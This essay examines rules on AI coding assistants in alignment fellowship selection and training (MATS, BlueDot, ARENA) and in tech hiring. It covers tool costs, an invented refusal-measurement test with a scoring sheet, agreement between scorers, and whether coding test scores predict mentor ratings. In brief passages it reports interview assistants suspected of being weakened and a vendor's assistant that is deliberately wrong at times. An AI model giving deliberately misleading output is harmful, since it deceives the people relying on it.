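Alexis Wang found a problem of the same kind in another project from BlueDot's January 2026 sprint, which examined a benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency of models to side with whoever is asking. The benchmark gives a model a real moral conflict from Reddit, then the same conflict rewritten from the other person's point of view, and counts the model as sycophantic if it takes the narrator's side both times. Wang found that 52% of the rewritten posts had lost important details in the automated rewriting. Keeping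 only the faithful ones lowered the measured rate of sycophancy by 13 percentage points. Someone had to compare the posts to find these errors, because even a correct summary of the benchmark's code could have missed them.

So participants should test the code as well as ask about it. They can read 20 examples of the data, or run the script on a case whose answer they already know. The random-label test of the lie-detection script would take only a few minutes. Nanda goes further and, if an agent wrote most of the code, recommends reimplementing key experiments by hand before writing up the project.

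Nanda gave that advice in September 2025 and Dower wrote in March 2026, after coding agents had improved a great deal, which may explain part of the difference. Reimplementing everything would also use up most of a sprint. But the MATS fellow's trouble came after the improvement, and an applicant can test the main result quickly. An assessor who allows agents could ask every applicant to report one such test, and would learn something about their judgment from their choice of test.

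### Who pays for the tools

The more paid tools outperform free ones, the more unfair a permissive rule is to poorer applicants. Nanda writes in his guide that the best paid models are far better than free ChatGPT and that a $20 monthly subscription makes a big difference. The problem was smaller in 2025 because Gemini 2.5 Pro, his main recommendation, was free to use and Cursor had a free version for students, but either company could change its pricing.

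Even a modest advantage can have a large effect on who gets in when places are scarce. Suppose half the applicants have a better agent, which adds five points to their marks. The two halves are otherwise equally good, and marks within each half are normally distributed with a standard deviation of ten points. If the programme takes the top tenth of all applicants, about 71% of the places go to the half with the better agent. If the agent added only two points, that half would still get about 59%.

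The aim of matching working conditions doesn't justify letting applicants' results depend on which AI tools they can afford. MATS gives each Winter 2027 fellow $24,000 for compute, so fellows' own money should matter much less after admission than before it. An applicant who has only a free chatbot is therefore working under worse conditions than the job would offer, and the test underestimates their ability.

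BlueDot has a milder version of the problem. Four days after telling participants to use AI for all their code, Dower announced small grants for the sprint, usually $50 to $100 for first experiments and up to $500 for promising projects. BlueDot pays for computing and direct access to models where a project needs it, but normally not for subscriptions such as Claude Pro, ChatGPT Plus or Cursor. Participants who can't afford a good coding agent will get less done in their 30 hours. They won't lose their place on the sprint, but BlueDot features the best projects, and a published project can help with a participant's next application.

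If a programme supplies one assistant to everybody, as MATS did in its Autumn 2026 coding test, the assistant has to be good for the test to resemble working conditions. Supplying a good one is cheap when there are few people left. At $20 each, a month's subscription for 32 people in an exploration phase costs $640, while the same subscription for the roughly 1,700 people in the second stage of MATS's empirical track would cost about $34,000. For a large first round, a programme could recommend a free model that is good enough for the task, roughly as Nanda did in 2025, if one still exists when applications open.

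## The case for requiring assistants and grading their use

A programme that supplies the assistant can also watch applicants use it. Under a permissive rule such as Neel Nanda's, the assessor reads only the finished work. Some employers instead expect candidates to use an assistant during the test, and they watch how candidates use it and count this towards the score. Datadog, a software company, tells candidates for certain roles that they may be "explicitly allowed (and expected)" to use AI in a coding interview, and that it wants to see how effectively they use it.

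The main argument for requiring assistants and grading their use is that the job now consists mainly of directing AI agents. Elicit, which makes AI tools for researchers, says in *Engineering interviews in the era of agents* that its engineers spend most of their day steering teams of agents. It therefore wants candidates who can both direct a model and follow what it is doing.

Watching also helps because a good submission may be mostly the AI's work. GitLab, another software company, has engineering candidates review code and point out its faults. In April 2026, GitLab's *AI-Native Hiring Working Group* estimated that AI assistants can find 90 to 99% of common faults. A candidate who pastes a list from a chat window might now hand in the same answer as one who understood every fault. An interviewer who watches them work has a much better chance of telling them apart.

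### What employers ask candidates to do

Meta began using an AI-enabled coding interview in October 2025. The most detailed account is *Meta's AI-Enabled Coding Interview* by King, a former Meta engineer who now sells interview preparation and has talked to candidates about the format. Canva announced its version in June 2025. Newton explains the reasons for it, and *AI Interview Success* (Hörnlund, 2025) describes what an interviewer looks for. *Why DoorDash is rebuilding its engineering interviews around AI* (Rudovol and Danilychev, 2026) describes the food-delivery company's format.

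| | Meta | Canva | DoorDash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Fix a bug in an unfamiliar project, add a feature, then make it cope with larger inputs | Solve an open-ended problem, such as controlling take-offs and landings at a busy airport | Extend starter code for a realistic product, such as an order-dispatch system |
| Tool | Meta's built-in chat panel, with a choice of models | The candidate's own | The candidate's own, on a shared screen; free versions are enough |
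| Time | 60 minutes | Not stated | 60 minutes |
| Scoring | Problem solving, code quality, verification, communication | Problem solving, technical depth and ownership, effective collaboration with AI | Getting oriented, using AI and checking its output, debugging, managing scope, explaining trade-offs |

Of these rules, Meta's comes closest to merely permitting AI. Wahome, a former Meta employee, reports in *Using AI in Meta's AI-assisted coding interview (with real prompts and examples)* that Meta tells candidates in its preparation material that using AI is optional and doesn't affect the result, but doubts that this is quite true in practice. Meta uses the same four criteria in its other coding interview, which candidates still take without AI.

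Google is piloting an interview in which candidates debug and improve existing code with its own model, Gemini, and interviewers assess their "AI fluency", according to Exponent's *Google's AI-Assisted Coding Interview (2026 Guide)* (2026). GitLab's working group proposed something similar with the company's assistant, Duo, so that candidates who already pay for good tools would have no advantage.

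DoorDash needed several attempts to get its interview right. In its first exercise, many candidates spent 15 to 20 of their 60 minutes working out what the code did, so Rudovol and Danilychev now favour smaller projects. Many early candidates also had little experience of AI tools, or thought that using them fully would be cheating. The company now sends all candidates a guide beforehand.

### The nearest cases in alignment

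No alignment organisation appears to publish a test that requires an assistant and grades its use. MATS came closest in Autumn 2026 with its "applied AI assessment", the 90-minute test with a built-in copilot. *My MATS 11.0 application experience*, an applicant's account, doesn't mention having to use the copilot or being marked on how well they used it. If MATS ran the test on CodeSignal, as it had in an earlier round, its staff could have read every applicant's conversation with the copilot, but they may not have scored it. Apollo Research wants people who use coding agents daily but doesn't describe how it checks this.

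The World Bank's Development Impact department, a research employer outside alignment, plans to ask candidates in its next recruitment round for their AI chat transcripts along with their code, and to add a score for how they used and corrected the tools. This takes less staff time than watching candidates work. But an applicant could do the real work with one assistant, then produce a tidy transcript with another.

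### A 90-minute test for alignment

In this invented test, the assessor gives each applicant a coding agent and a small repository for measuring how often two language models, A and B, refuse harmful requests. The repository contains the code, 400 requests, both models' saved answers and a draft summary. According to the summary, B is safer because it refused 80% of the requests and A refused 70%. The applicant must repair a script that crashes, decide whether the summary is right, and explain their conclusion to a colleague.

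The summary is wrong because the script counts blank answers as refusals. B reasons at length before replying, and the code cuts the model off at a fixed length. On 200 of the 400 requests, B reached that limit before it had replied, so the saved answer is blank. Whoever wrote the script left a comment explaining that a blank means the model declined, which was true of an older model.

B refused 120 of the 200 requests it answered. The script also counts the 200 blanks as refusals, which gives 320 out of 400, or 80%. An applicant who notices the blanks may drop them, get 120 out of 200, or 60%, and conclude that A is safer. That isn't justified either, since B may have reasoned longest about one kind of request. B's true rate could be anywhere from 30%, if none of the blanks would have been refusals, to 80%, if all of them would have been. A's 70% falls inside that range, so the saved answers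 don't show which model refuses more. To find out, someone needs to rerun the 200 blank requests with a higher limit.

The applicant might get 10 minutes of introduction, an hour with the agent on a shared screen, and 20 minutes of questions with the agent closed. The crash is a warm-up. i0exception's *Designing an AI-Native Technical Screen* describes a one-hour bug hunt that also began with a bug that took almost no reading to fix.

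| | No marks | Half marks | Full marks | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting up the task | Leaves no time to check the summary | Checks the code but never plans to look at the answers | Decides early what to delegate and what to inspect in person | 10 |
| Instructing the agent | Doesn't notice that the agent is working on the wrong question | Loses time because the agent lacked information | Gives the agent what it needs, in any wording | 10 |
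| Finding the error | Accepts the 80% | Sees that blanks count as refusals, but not why they are blank | Traces the blanks to the length limit and confirms it on a few cases | 40 |
| Explaining the result | Repeats the agent's conclusion | Drops the blanks and reports 60% | Explains why the data can't rank the models and what to run next | 40 |

The weights can determine whether one candidate outscores another. Suppose Hana writes a careful plan, briefs the agent well and has a second agent criticise the work, but drops the blanks and reports 60%. She gets 10 + 10 + 20 + 20 = 60. Ivo starts with a vague request and wastes ten minutes, then opens the saved answers, finds the cut-off and explains it properly. He gets 5 + 5 + 40 + 40 = 90. If each row were worth 25 points, they would tie at 75, although only Ivo reached a conclusion that a colleague could rely on.

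The sheet gives 80 points for the error and the explanation, so it mostly measures the result, as a permissive test would. Watching still helps the assessor see whether the applicant suspected the blanks or the agent pointed them out. If the agent did, the assessor can use the last 20 minutes to find out whether the applicant understood the point or just agreed with it.

A strong agent may well find this error from a one-line request. The assessor should therefore keep one necessary fact out of the repository, such as the length limit, so that applicants have to ask for it. The programme should also run the agent alone on the task before each round. This would be better than weakening the agent, because applicants will never use a deliberately bad tool on the job, and those who don't know about the change may waste the hour wondering what they are doing wrong. Several of Meta's candidates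 suspect that Meta weakens its agent. One told King that the AI revealed all the bugs when asked at home to describe the project, but mentioned none when it described the code in the interview. Codility, which sells coding tests, openly offers an assistant that is sometimes wrong on purpose.

### Skill with a tool dates quickly

In the Meta interview that King describes, the assistant can't edit files, so candidates have to paste in its code or type it themselves. Coding agents now edit and run code on their own, so practising for that chat panel would teach candidates a habit with little use. The tasks also go out of date. After Elicit wrote a new take-home test, Anthropic released Opus 4.5, which more or less solved it at the first attempt.

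Elicit responds by building interviews around prioritisation, taste and communication, which it expects to stay relevant for longer as models improve. That seems right, though its criteria also include running and keeping track of several agents at once, which better software could soon make easy. Elicit also expects that checking a model's code by eye will one day be mostly a waste of time. But an alignment researcher will still have to decide whether 200 blank answers count as refusals, whoever wrote the code. The objection is therefore strong against a test that gives many marks for handling the agent, but fairly weak against one that gives ten marks for it.

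### Scorers may reward a style of prompting

CodePath, a training organisation, gives more marks for prompting than for debugging in its *AI301 Readiness Assessment*, the entry test for one of its courses. Debugging an app with AI is worth 50 points, a prompting challenge without AI is worth 75, and the pass mark is 60%. Full marks for prompting would therefore be just enough to pass without any marks for debugging, but not the reverse.

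Canva tries to avoid this problem. Hörnlund counts it against candidates if they show off advanced prompting and lose sight of the task, or if they leave too much to the AI. This helps with the showiest candidates, but interviewers can still disagree about how much delegation is too much.

No published study seems to have measured how well interviewers agree when they score candidates' use of AI. Researchers have measured agreement on similar judgments, usually with kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), two researchers rated how far each of 20 people had delegated to AI on a five-level scale. They chose the same level only half the time, though they were never more than one level apart, and their kappa was 0.65. A one-level difference can easily decide who gets a place when many applicants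 have similar scores. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026), pairs of coders rated how well people had broken down a task in their prompts, with kappas between 0.52 and 0.65.

Raters agreed much better in *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), a study of a programming course, with a kappa of 0.86. They used a checklist of six components, including whether the student had given the AI a role and described the difficulty. Such a checklist is easy to apply consistently because raters check whether particular things are in the prompt, but this is also how they end up rewarding a style of prompting. For example, Ivo might type three words, open the right file and still receive almost no marks.

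Using several scorers is a better remedy. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds*, the average of three coders' ratings of how clearly people had stated their goals was a good deal more reliable than one coder's rating. Sierra, which makes AI agents for customer service, has interviewers work in pairs for a similar reason. In *The AI-native interview*, it describes giving candidates two hours to build a product they have planned with the interviewers, and admits that this is hard to standardise. But a second interviewer doubles the staff time for a test that already needs someone to watch it.

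### People who avoid assistants

Candidates with little AI experience often struggled in Canva's pilot. Newton's explanation is that they could code but lacked judgment about how to guide the AI. Some people are inexperienced because they have had no access to good tools, and others because they avoid them on principle. An alignment programme will probably get more applicants of the second kind than Canva does, because some of its applicants think the companies that sell these tools are reckless.

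Employers reply that the job involves the tools, so people who won't use them couldn't do it. An organisation can give people who haven't used them notice and a chance to practise. Meta provides a practice environment, and candidates told King it was among the most useful parts of their preparation. Rudovol and Danilychev argue that the new format helps people from physics or mathematics, who may reason well but write code slowly. They give no figures, but many alignment applicants fit that description.

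This reply works better for a job than for a training programme. If a week's practice is enough to prepare for the test, a fellowship could admit people who can't yet direct agents well and teach them in the first week. Selecting for this skill would make sense only if some people remain bad at it after practising, and nobody has shown how common that is.

### Whether the scores predict anything

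Newton writes that Canva's AI-assisted interviews are giving "strong predictive signals" about candidates' performance, but doesn't say how Canva measured this. Codility advertises six studies of the validity of its own AI skills assessment, but its *Inspect the methodology behind your assessment results* gives no figure for how well scores from AI-assisted live interviews predict performance at work. There appears to be no independent study of this.

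MATS could fairly easily test whether marks for using the copilot predict mentors' evaluations any better than the test score alone, since it already compares selection scores with those evaluations. If it kept the copilot conversations from Autumn 2026, two people could score them on a sheet like the one above, without knowing which applicants got in.

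## The case for a different rule at each stage

For its empirical track, MATS looks for people with a solid understanding of Python "with and without AI coding tools". One test can't easily check both. The mixed position is that an organisation should decide at each stage whether to ban, permit or require AI assistance, because each rule suits some stages.

### Anthropic's rules for candidates

Anthropic's guidance is the clearest published example of this approach. Candidates must write the first draft of their résumé and application answers themselves, but can then ask Claude to refine it, for example by helping them quantify a project they led. To prepare for interviews, they can use Claude to research the company and practise. In take-homes and live interviews, they must work without it unless Anthropic tells them otherwise, as it does for its performance-engineering take-home.

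Anthropic can set a looser rule at the start because it tests candidates again later. It learns little about someone's writing from an application that Claude has polished, but in interviews it hears them explain themselves without Claude. The Decoder reports in *Anthropic bans AI tools during job interviews* that candidates go through up to five rounds of interviews and tests, including a "culture interview" about their values and ethical dilemmas. A ban makes sense there because the interviewer is asking about the candidate's own values.

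The default ban on AI in take-homes is harder to defend, because nobody watches candidates do them.

The rules used to be simpler. In February 2025 Anthropic's form asked people not to use AI assistants while applying. Burleigh (2025) reported the request on 4 February in *AI company Anthropic's ironic warning to job candidates*, and Fortune (2025) was still covering it on 19 May. dev.ua's *It's an integral part of being a software engineer these days*, citing Business Insider, reports that managers then decided to change the rule. The new guidance is dated 10 July. Burleigh (2025), in *$61.5 billion tech giant Anthropic has made a major hiring U-turn*, dates the original ban to May, but it was at least three months older.

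Burleigh suggests that the old rule was hard to police and seemed unfair when Anthropic was using Claude to write job descriptions and improve interview questions. Anthropic says it changed the rule because its staff use Claude every day and it wants people who work well with Claude. Calling the change a "U-turn" is a little strong, because the company relaxed the rule for written materials but kept it for most tests and interviews. Jimmy Gould, its head of talent, called the new approach intentional but not "revolutionary".

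Anthropic promised to review the guidance regularly as AI improved. A year later, the page was still dated July 2025, and no newer version seems to have appeared. Anthropic may not have needed to update it, because it can permit AI in a particular test without rewriting the general rule. But this means candidates can't tell from the general rule what a particular test will allow.

### Complying with MATS's rules

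The largest known exception to MATS's general ban on model-written applications was Neel Nanda's stream in August 2025. MATS required a general pre-application for every stream, including his. His applicants therefore had to write the pre-application without a language model, and were then strongly encouraged to use one for a research task of 12 hours or more.

To comply with both rules, an applicant has to assume that the ban applies and check each form for explicit permission. Permission for one form doesn't carry over to the next. An applicant who drafted a paragraph with Gemini for Nanda's write-up and then pasted it into an essay for another stream would break the rule, even though the paragraph was allowed in the write-up. Likewise, an applicant who may use the copilot inside a coding test shouldn't assume that they may also open Claude in another window.

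Accounts from earlier applicants are a poor guide because the test has changed. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* explains that three rounds in a row used the same CodeSignal test, and the summer 2026 round used a custom one. The copilot test followed in autumn.

The word "write" in MATS's ban is also unclear. It clearly covers an essay that a model composed, but it may not cover asking a model to criticise a draft or correct the grammar. Anthropic explicitly allows both. Someone applying to Anthropic and MATS would be wise to use a model to polish only the Anthropic application, or to ask MATS what its ban covers.

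An internal MATS review dated 10 May 2026, *MATS fellow selection*, recommended a more explicit policy on AI use for the autumn round. MATS left its general rule unchanged for Winter 2027, but it may have put clearer instructions on individual forms, where they would help most.

### Core exercises and routine code

Under the mixed position, the rule in training depends on how much the trainee can learn from the work. Trainees code the core exercises by hand and ask an assistant for routine code, such as plots and logging (recording a program's results as it runs). Once they start their own projects, they can use agents.

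Someone building a small language model would write the attention step without an assistant, making their own mistakes. They could then select the training loop, ask an assistant to record and plot the error at each step, and glance over the result. If an axis is mislabelled, they will probably notice and have lost nothing.

This division saves time for the exercises that matter. *How to work through the ARENA program on your own*, written by someone who had recently finished the course, reports that participants spend six to seven hours a day on pair programming. A pair who lose an hour to a plotting library have lost about a seventh of their day. The author's course ended with a week-long project. That is a natural point to bring in agents, since *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* describes coding assistants as essential in its authors' research projects.

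A trainee can decide which side of the line some code falls on by asking whether a mistake in it would teach them anything about the model or the experiment. This test works for axis labels but not always for logging. In an invented example, a trainee tests a classifier on 1,000 texts in batches of 300, so the last batch has only 100. The classifier gets 90% right in each of the first three batches and 30% in the last, because the hardest texts are at the end of the file. Overall, it classifies 840 of the 1,000 texts correctly, or 84%. But the assistant's logging code will record 75% if it averages the four batch scores.

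Writing the logging code is routine, but deciding what to average is part of the experiment, so the trainee should make that decision and let the assistant write the code. This division is finer than "core exercises by hand, the rest by assistant", and a beginner may need a teacher to point it out.

*A Proposal for a Better ARENA* would separate the two kinds of work more sharply. Applicants would learn the material in ARENA's exercises before the course and take a test on it, possibly an automated quiz. The course would become a series of week-long research sprints. Trainees would get more practice at research, but they would do the core exercises at home, where nobody would see whether they wrote the code themselves. A quiz might show that an applicant knows what attention weights are without showing that they could debug code whose weights don't add up to one.

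### Agents for code, people for first drafts

In the *Lab Policy on AI in Writing & Communication*, John Hewitt, who runs a computer science research group at Columbia University, expects students to use agents for coding but requires them to write the first draft of everything themselves, from papers to Slack messages. They can still use AI for things like diagrams in a first draft.

Hewitt finds that AI-written text influences people too much even when they edit it heavily. If so, Anthropic is right to insist that candidates write their own draft before using AI to polish it. Hewitt also wants students to write out their own mathematics, because people often discover as they write that they have skipped a detail. A student who writes the equations first can compare them with the agent's code, and any difference is a possible bug. If a model derives the equations from the code instead, the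 two may agree even though both are wrong.

Students must also be able to answer the "first follow-up", a labmate's first reasonable question about the work, without checking with an assistant. Hewitt doesn't know when Python frees memory while his model runs, and nobody in the lab needs him to. But a labmate might well ask how many tokens a model was allowed for reasoning before the code cut it off. An agent might set the limit at 500 and not mention it, even though the lab knows the model needs thousands.

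The follow-up rule makes sense for people who delegate a lot. They have to understand what their colleagues would care about, but they don't have to read every line, and new students get time to learn what matters to their colleagues. Sonar similarly tells job candidates to ask themselves whether they could go deeper if the interviewer wanted them to. The rule's weakness is that it depends on somebody asking the right question. In the lie-detection experiment, a labmate who asks how the researcher split the data will expose the leak, but the group will miss it if everyone asks about the probe instead.

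Hewitt worries that people who don't use a skill will lose it or never develop it. That applies to programming as much as to writing, yet he lets agents do the programming. He answers that some technical skills may matter less in future, while clear thinking and communication will always matter. An experienced programmer can take that risk more easily than a beginner who has never debugged a training loop. Hewitt's policy therefore seems to suit someone who has finished a bootcamp better than someone starting one.

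### A rule for each stage

The table gives the rule that seems to fit each stage. Its rule for take-homes differs from Anthropic's default because a ban on AI assistance is hard to enforce there.

| Stage | Skill in question | Rule that fits | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written application | Having one's own reasons and ideas | Own first draft, then AI for polishing | A model writes the draft and the applicant edits it |
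| Basic coding check | Programming unaided | Ban, with somebody watching | Nearly everyone passes, so it can't rank applicants |
| Take-home | Completing a realistic task and judging the result | Any tool, followed by questions about the work | The agent does everything and the questions are too shallow to show it |
| Live technical interview | Directing and correcting an agent | Require an assistant that the organisation supplies | Interviewers reward a style of prompting |
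| Interview on research or values | Explaining and defending one's own views | Ban | The candidate reads out generated answers |
| Core training exercise | Understanding how the method works | By hand, with AI only as a tutor | A tired trainee asks for the answer |
| Routine code in training | Getting to the next exercise quickly | Assistant | The code contains a decision that changes the result |
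| Research project | Producing findings that others can rely on | Agents for code, own first draft of the write-up | The researcher can't explain what the agent ran |

Elicit has already met candidates in remote interviews who used AI in real time to answer screening questions, and others who seemed to be reciting answers a model had written beforehand.

Few organisations need every row. A short course with little or no selection could use only the last three, and an employer that watches candidates work for two days may not need a take-home test.

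### Misreading the rules

The more rules an organisation has, the more chances applicants have to get one wrong. The Autumn 2026 applicant to MATS filled in a general form, took two tests, applied to nine streams and had an interview, so they had to check what was allowed 13 times. If an applicant had a 2% chance of misreading the rule each time, independently of the others, they would have a 23% chance of making at least one mistake. A single default rule for all the stream forms would reduce the risk considerably.

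Applicants who misread the rule on AI use can lose a place. They may be disqualified for using AI where it is banned, or compete unaided against people with agents because they didn't realise AI was allowed. Cautious applicants will tend to avoid AI even where it is allowed, and the organisation will never find out that they misread the rule.

MATS reports that it labelled 24 of the 393 people who took its research-taste test in summer 2026 as "Cheated". It is unclear how many of them knew they were breaking a rule. An organisation could better distinguish deliberate cheating from honest mistakes by asking every applicant which tools they used, since someone who made an honest mistake has no reason to hide it. Sonar promises not to penalise candidates who disclose that they used AI in a take-home, and Datadog warns that it may disqualify candidates who use AI without disclosing it.

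Each test should also state its own rule at the top. Anthropic suggests the sentence "You may use Claude for this coding challenge", which is a good start. A second sentence could clarify whether candidates may hand over the whole task or use a different company's agent.

### When routine work changes

Elicit's rules also vary by stage. It bars AI from interviews on values, product sense and system design, and from some basic coding tasks, but wants candidates to use it in deeper technical sessions. It already doubts that it should bar AI from system design interviews, because its engineers now design systems with agents. It expects to keep AI out of the values interview the longest.

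Trainers also have to revise which exercises trainees do by hand. Writing an attention step may become as routine as plotting for researchers who only test models from the outside, but the need to understand it will last longer for those who study what happens inside a model. A bootcamp could ask former trainees which hand-written exercises later helped them catch an AI agent's mistake, and let new trainees use AI for the ones nobody mentioned. Former trainees may not know what helped them, but their answers would be better than the teachers' guesses.

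This is a drawback of the mixed position more than a reason to reject it. A single rule also goes out of date, as Anthropic's did in 2025, though the organisation then has only one rule to rewrite.

### Weighing the stages against each other

Even with the right rule for each test, an organisation still has to decide how to combine the results, and that decision can change who is admitted. Suppose Jana scores 90 unaided and 60 with an agent, while Karim scores 65 and 80. If the two tests count equally, Jana wins by 75 to 72.5. If the assisted test counts for 60%, Karim wins by 74 to 72. If the unaided test comes first and has a pass mark of 70, Karim is rejected before he takes the assisted test, whatever the weights.

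Among the 393 people who took MATS's research-taste test, scores on the test had a rank correlation of only 0.03 with MATS's composite score, which it derives from the written application. MATS also compared the composite with results from the five-hour take-home set by Anthropic and OpenAI, and found a correlation of 0.05 among 87 people. Those 87 had already passed several rounds, and with so few people the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from −0.17 to 0.26. Still, an organisation that changed the weights on scores like these would probably admit quite different people.

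There may be no single correct set of weights. The MATS review found that interpretability streams favoured applicants with strong mathematics and research skills, while streams working on AI control and oversight put more value on software engineering and soft skills. It recommended showing reviewers separate advisory scores suited to each group of streams. An interpretability mentor might give more weight to an unaided mathematics exercise, while a mentor who builds large evaluation systems might give more weight to how an applicant handles an agent. But these findings reflect mentors' preferences when choosing applicants, and the mentors could be wrong about which skills matter.

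## Whether unaided coding scores predict research performance

Applicants to three successive MATS cohorts took the same unaided coding test, and mentors later rated those who were admitted. High scorers were admitted more often, but they earned no better ratings than the other participants. This is weaker evidence against unaided coding tests than it appears, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have done.

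### An unsigned analysis

The figures come from an unsigned analysis, dated 10 May 2026, of MATS selection data. It draws on five cohorts' applications, mentors' evaluations, alumni publications and an alumni survey, and includes advice on selection for the Autumn 2026 round. Somebody at MATS, or working for it, almost certainly wrote it. But it's on a separate website, and MATS doesn't appear to have commented on it publicly, so MATS may not share its conclusions.

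A coding agent probably did much of the work. One of the 31 parts, *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?*, cites a CLAUDE.md file, where users of Anthropic's coding agent keep their instructions to it. The notes also describe a bug that would have left the CodeSignal columns empty without warning, but a preliminary check caught it.

The tables are a better guide than the written summaries, because the two don't always match. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* concludes that application data explain less than 25% of the variation in mentors' ratings, but its table gives 34% for one cohort and 26% for another.

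### Whether applicants really worked unaided

The cohorts are numbered 7.0, 8.0 and 9.0. *Apply to MATS 8.0* dates cohort 8.0 to summer 2025, with first-stage applications due on 18 April. Cohort 9.0 began in January 2026.

All three took CodeSignal's Industry Coding Assessment. CodeSignal's *What are the Industry Coding Assessment ICA rules* describes a single four-level project with a 90-minute limit and scores from 200 to 600. Each level adds features to the previous level's code, so candidates who wrote a poorly organised first version have to reorganise it later. The project needs no specialist knowledge, so it doesn't test machine learning or experimental design. CodeSignal built the test for companies hiring software engineers, as it explained in *Industry Coding Skills Evaluation Framework* (2021).

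An applicant to MATS 9.0, yeedrag, reports that AI was banned in that round. The evidence for the two earlier rounds is indirect. By April 2024, CodeSignal was flagging signs of ChatGPT use to employers as suspicious. It now lists the Industry and General tests under the same rules, and its guidance on the General test forbids AI even for looking up syntax. But by April 2024 CodeSignal also offered employers its own AI assistant, Cosmo, which MATS could in principle have switched on. A ban in all three rounds still seems much more likely.

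A ban doesn't guarantee that applicants worked unaided. The test was unmonitored in 9.0 and may have been in the other rounds too, so an applicant could have pasted the project into a chatbot and got a high score that had little to do with their own skill. If the test didn't predict research performance, undetected AI use may be part of the reason, because it would weaken any link between scores and later performance.

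### Admission and mentors' ratings

*Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* contains the main comparison. It compares the test scores with admission, then with the average of four ratings mentors gave each fellow for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and commitment to the mission.

| Cohort | Applicants with a score | Admitted | AUC for admission | Fellows with a score and a rating | Rank correlation with rating | Rough 95% range |
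|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 499 | 60 | 0.71 | 57 | −0.11 | −0.36 to 0.17 |
| 8.0 | 894 | 72 | 0.70 | 70 | −0.18 | −0.41 to 0.06 |
| 9.0 | 924 | 117 | 0.78 | 71 | +0.02 | −0.22 to 0.26 |

The analysis gives no ranges for the correlations with ratings, so the ranges in the last column are estimates from the sample sizes. The admission figures for 7.0 and 8.0 use a stand-in for acceptance, while those for 9.0 use actual offers.

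These AUCs show a fairly strong relationship between test scores and admission, but they provide little evidence about whether the test is any good. The score was an input to the second stage in all three rounds, so reviewers probably looked at it, which makes the relationship partly circular.

The analysis gives applicants flagged as cheats a score of zero, which may have raised these AUCs further. Zero is below the lowest possible test score, and reviewers presumably rejected nearly all of these applicants. For example, if 60 admitted applicants and 340 honest rejected ones give an AUC of 0.65, adding 40 flagged cheats, all rejected and all scored zero, raises it to 0.69, although the test is no better at ranking honest applicants. The effect on the correlations with ratings should be much smaller, since few flagged applicants can have become fellows.

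Each cohort is too small to show much about how test scores relate to mentors' ratings. In the 9.0 cohort, the true correlation could be as high as 0.26, which would make the test quite useful. But across all 198 fellows in the combined cohorts, the correlation is about −0.09, with a range of roughly −0.23 to 0.06. Among people MATS admitted, the test therefore had at best a slight positive relationship with mentors' ratings.

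The separate ratings contain a clue about why:

| Correlation of the test score with | Cohort 7.0 | Cohort 8.0 | Cohort 9.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment to the mission | −0.29 | −0.33 | −0.14 |
| AI safety knowledge | −0.18 | −0.33 | +0.05 |
| Research execution | −0.09 | −0.08 | −0.04 |
| Domain skill | −0.06 | −0.12 | +0.08 |

The writer calls these correlations small and inconsistent, but those for commitment are negative in every cohort. Good programmers might care less about AI safety, but it seems at least as likely that MATS admitted weak coders mainly when they showed unusual commitment or knowledge, while strong coders could get in without either. The negative correlation would then result from how MATS chose people and would not be evidence about coders in general.

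### Evidence from the summer 2026 round

Applicants to Cohort 10.0, in summer 2026, took a different test, which CodeSignal customised for MATS. It isn't clear whether they could use AI. According to *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?*, the test only modestly predicted whether at least one stream would rank an applicant (AUC 0.61, 676 people). It added almost no predictive value to the composite score, which combines marks for research skills, technical execution and soft skills.

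In the same round, MATS also used CodeSignal results to advance 14 applicants whose composite scores were too low to advance normally. *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* reports that streams ranked five of them, but none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. If the two groups were equally attractive to mentors, a difference this large would occur only about 4% of the time. So the coding test found some people whom mentors wanted and the composite would have missed. But this is again evidence about selectors' preferences, and the coding score itself may have impressed mentors.

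The five-hour take-home for Megastream, the stream run by Anthropic and OpenAI, is more useful because its designers worked independently of MATS's scoring. Among the 87 applicants who completed it, CodeSignal and take-home scores had a correlation of 0.15 (95% range −0.08 to 0.36). This estimate is higher than the composite's 0.05, and one would expect two engineering tests to agree at least that much. But the sample is far too small to distinguish 0.15 from zero. A study would need roughly 350 people to have an 80% chance of doing so.

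Megastream evidently took the take-home seriously, since the six people who got offers averaged about 32 points on it, compared with 22 for the 80 it rejected afterwards. But the take-home is itself a selection test, so a high correlation with it would show only that people who do well on one engineering task do well on another. Nobody has reported whether its scores predict research performance. The rule on AI use in the take-home isn't public, so we can't tell from these 87 people whether unaided coding scores predict assisted coding performance.

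Everyone who took the take-home had already passed several rounds, which narrows the differences between them. For example, the composite's AUC for predicting whether a stream ranked an applicant is 0.82 among all 1,683 applicants to the empirical track, but 0.68 among the 791 who reached the third stage. The higher figure is inflated because streams could not rank applicants whom the composite had eliminated. The lower figure excludes most of the weak applicants, who are presumably the easiest to identify with the composite.

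### How well mentors' ratings measure research

Mentor ratings can show whether a test predicts research performance only to the extent that they measure research performance themselves. MATS asks mentors for four ratings, but *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* finds that they mostly reflect one overall impression. The paper uses principal component analysis to find the single combined score that captures the most variation between fellows. If the four ratings were unrelated, that score would capture about 25% of the variation. It captured 60% in MATS 7.0, 66% in 8.0 and 69% in 9.0.

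This may be a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow rates them higher on everything. Or good researchers may tend to be good at all four things. Either way, the ratings can't separate someone who writes excellent experiments from someone who is pleasant to supervise and knows the literature. If coding skill mainly improves the experiments, the overall impression will dilute its effect on the ratings.

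The marks are also so close together that differences in mentors' strictness could easily reorder half the cohort. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports that the middle half of fellows in MATS 8.0 averaged between 6.6 and 7.8 out of 10. MATS has nearly as many mentors as fellows, so most mentors rate only one or two people, and a strict mentor's 7 may mean the same as a generous mentor's 8.

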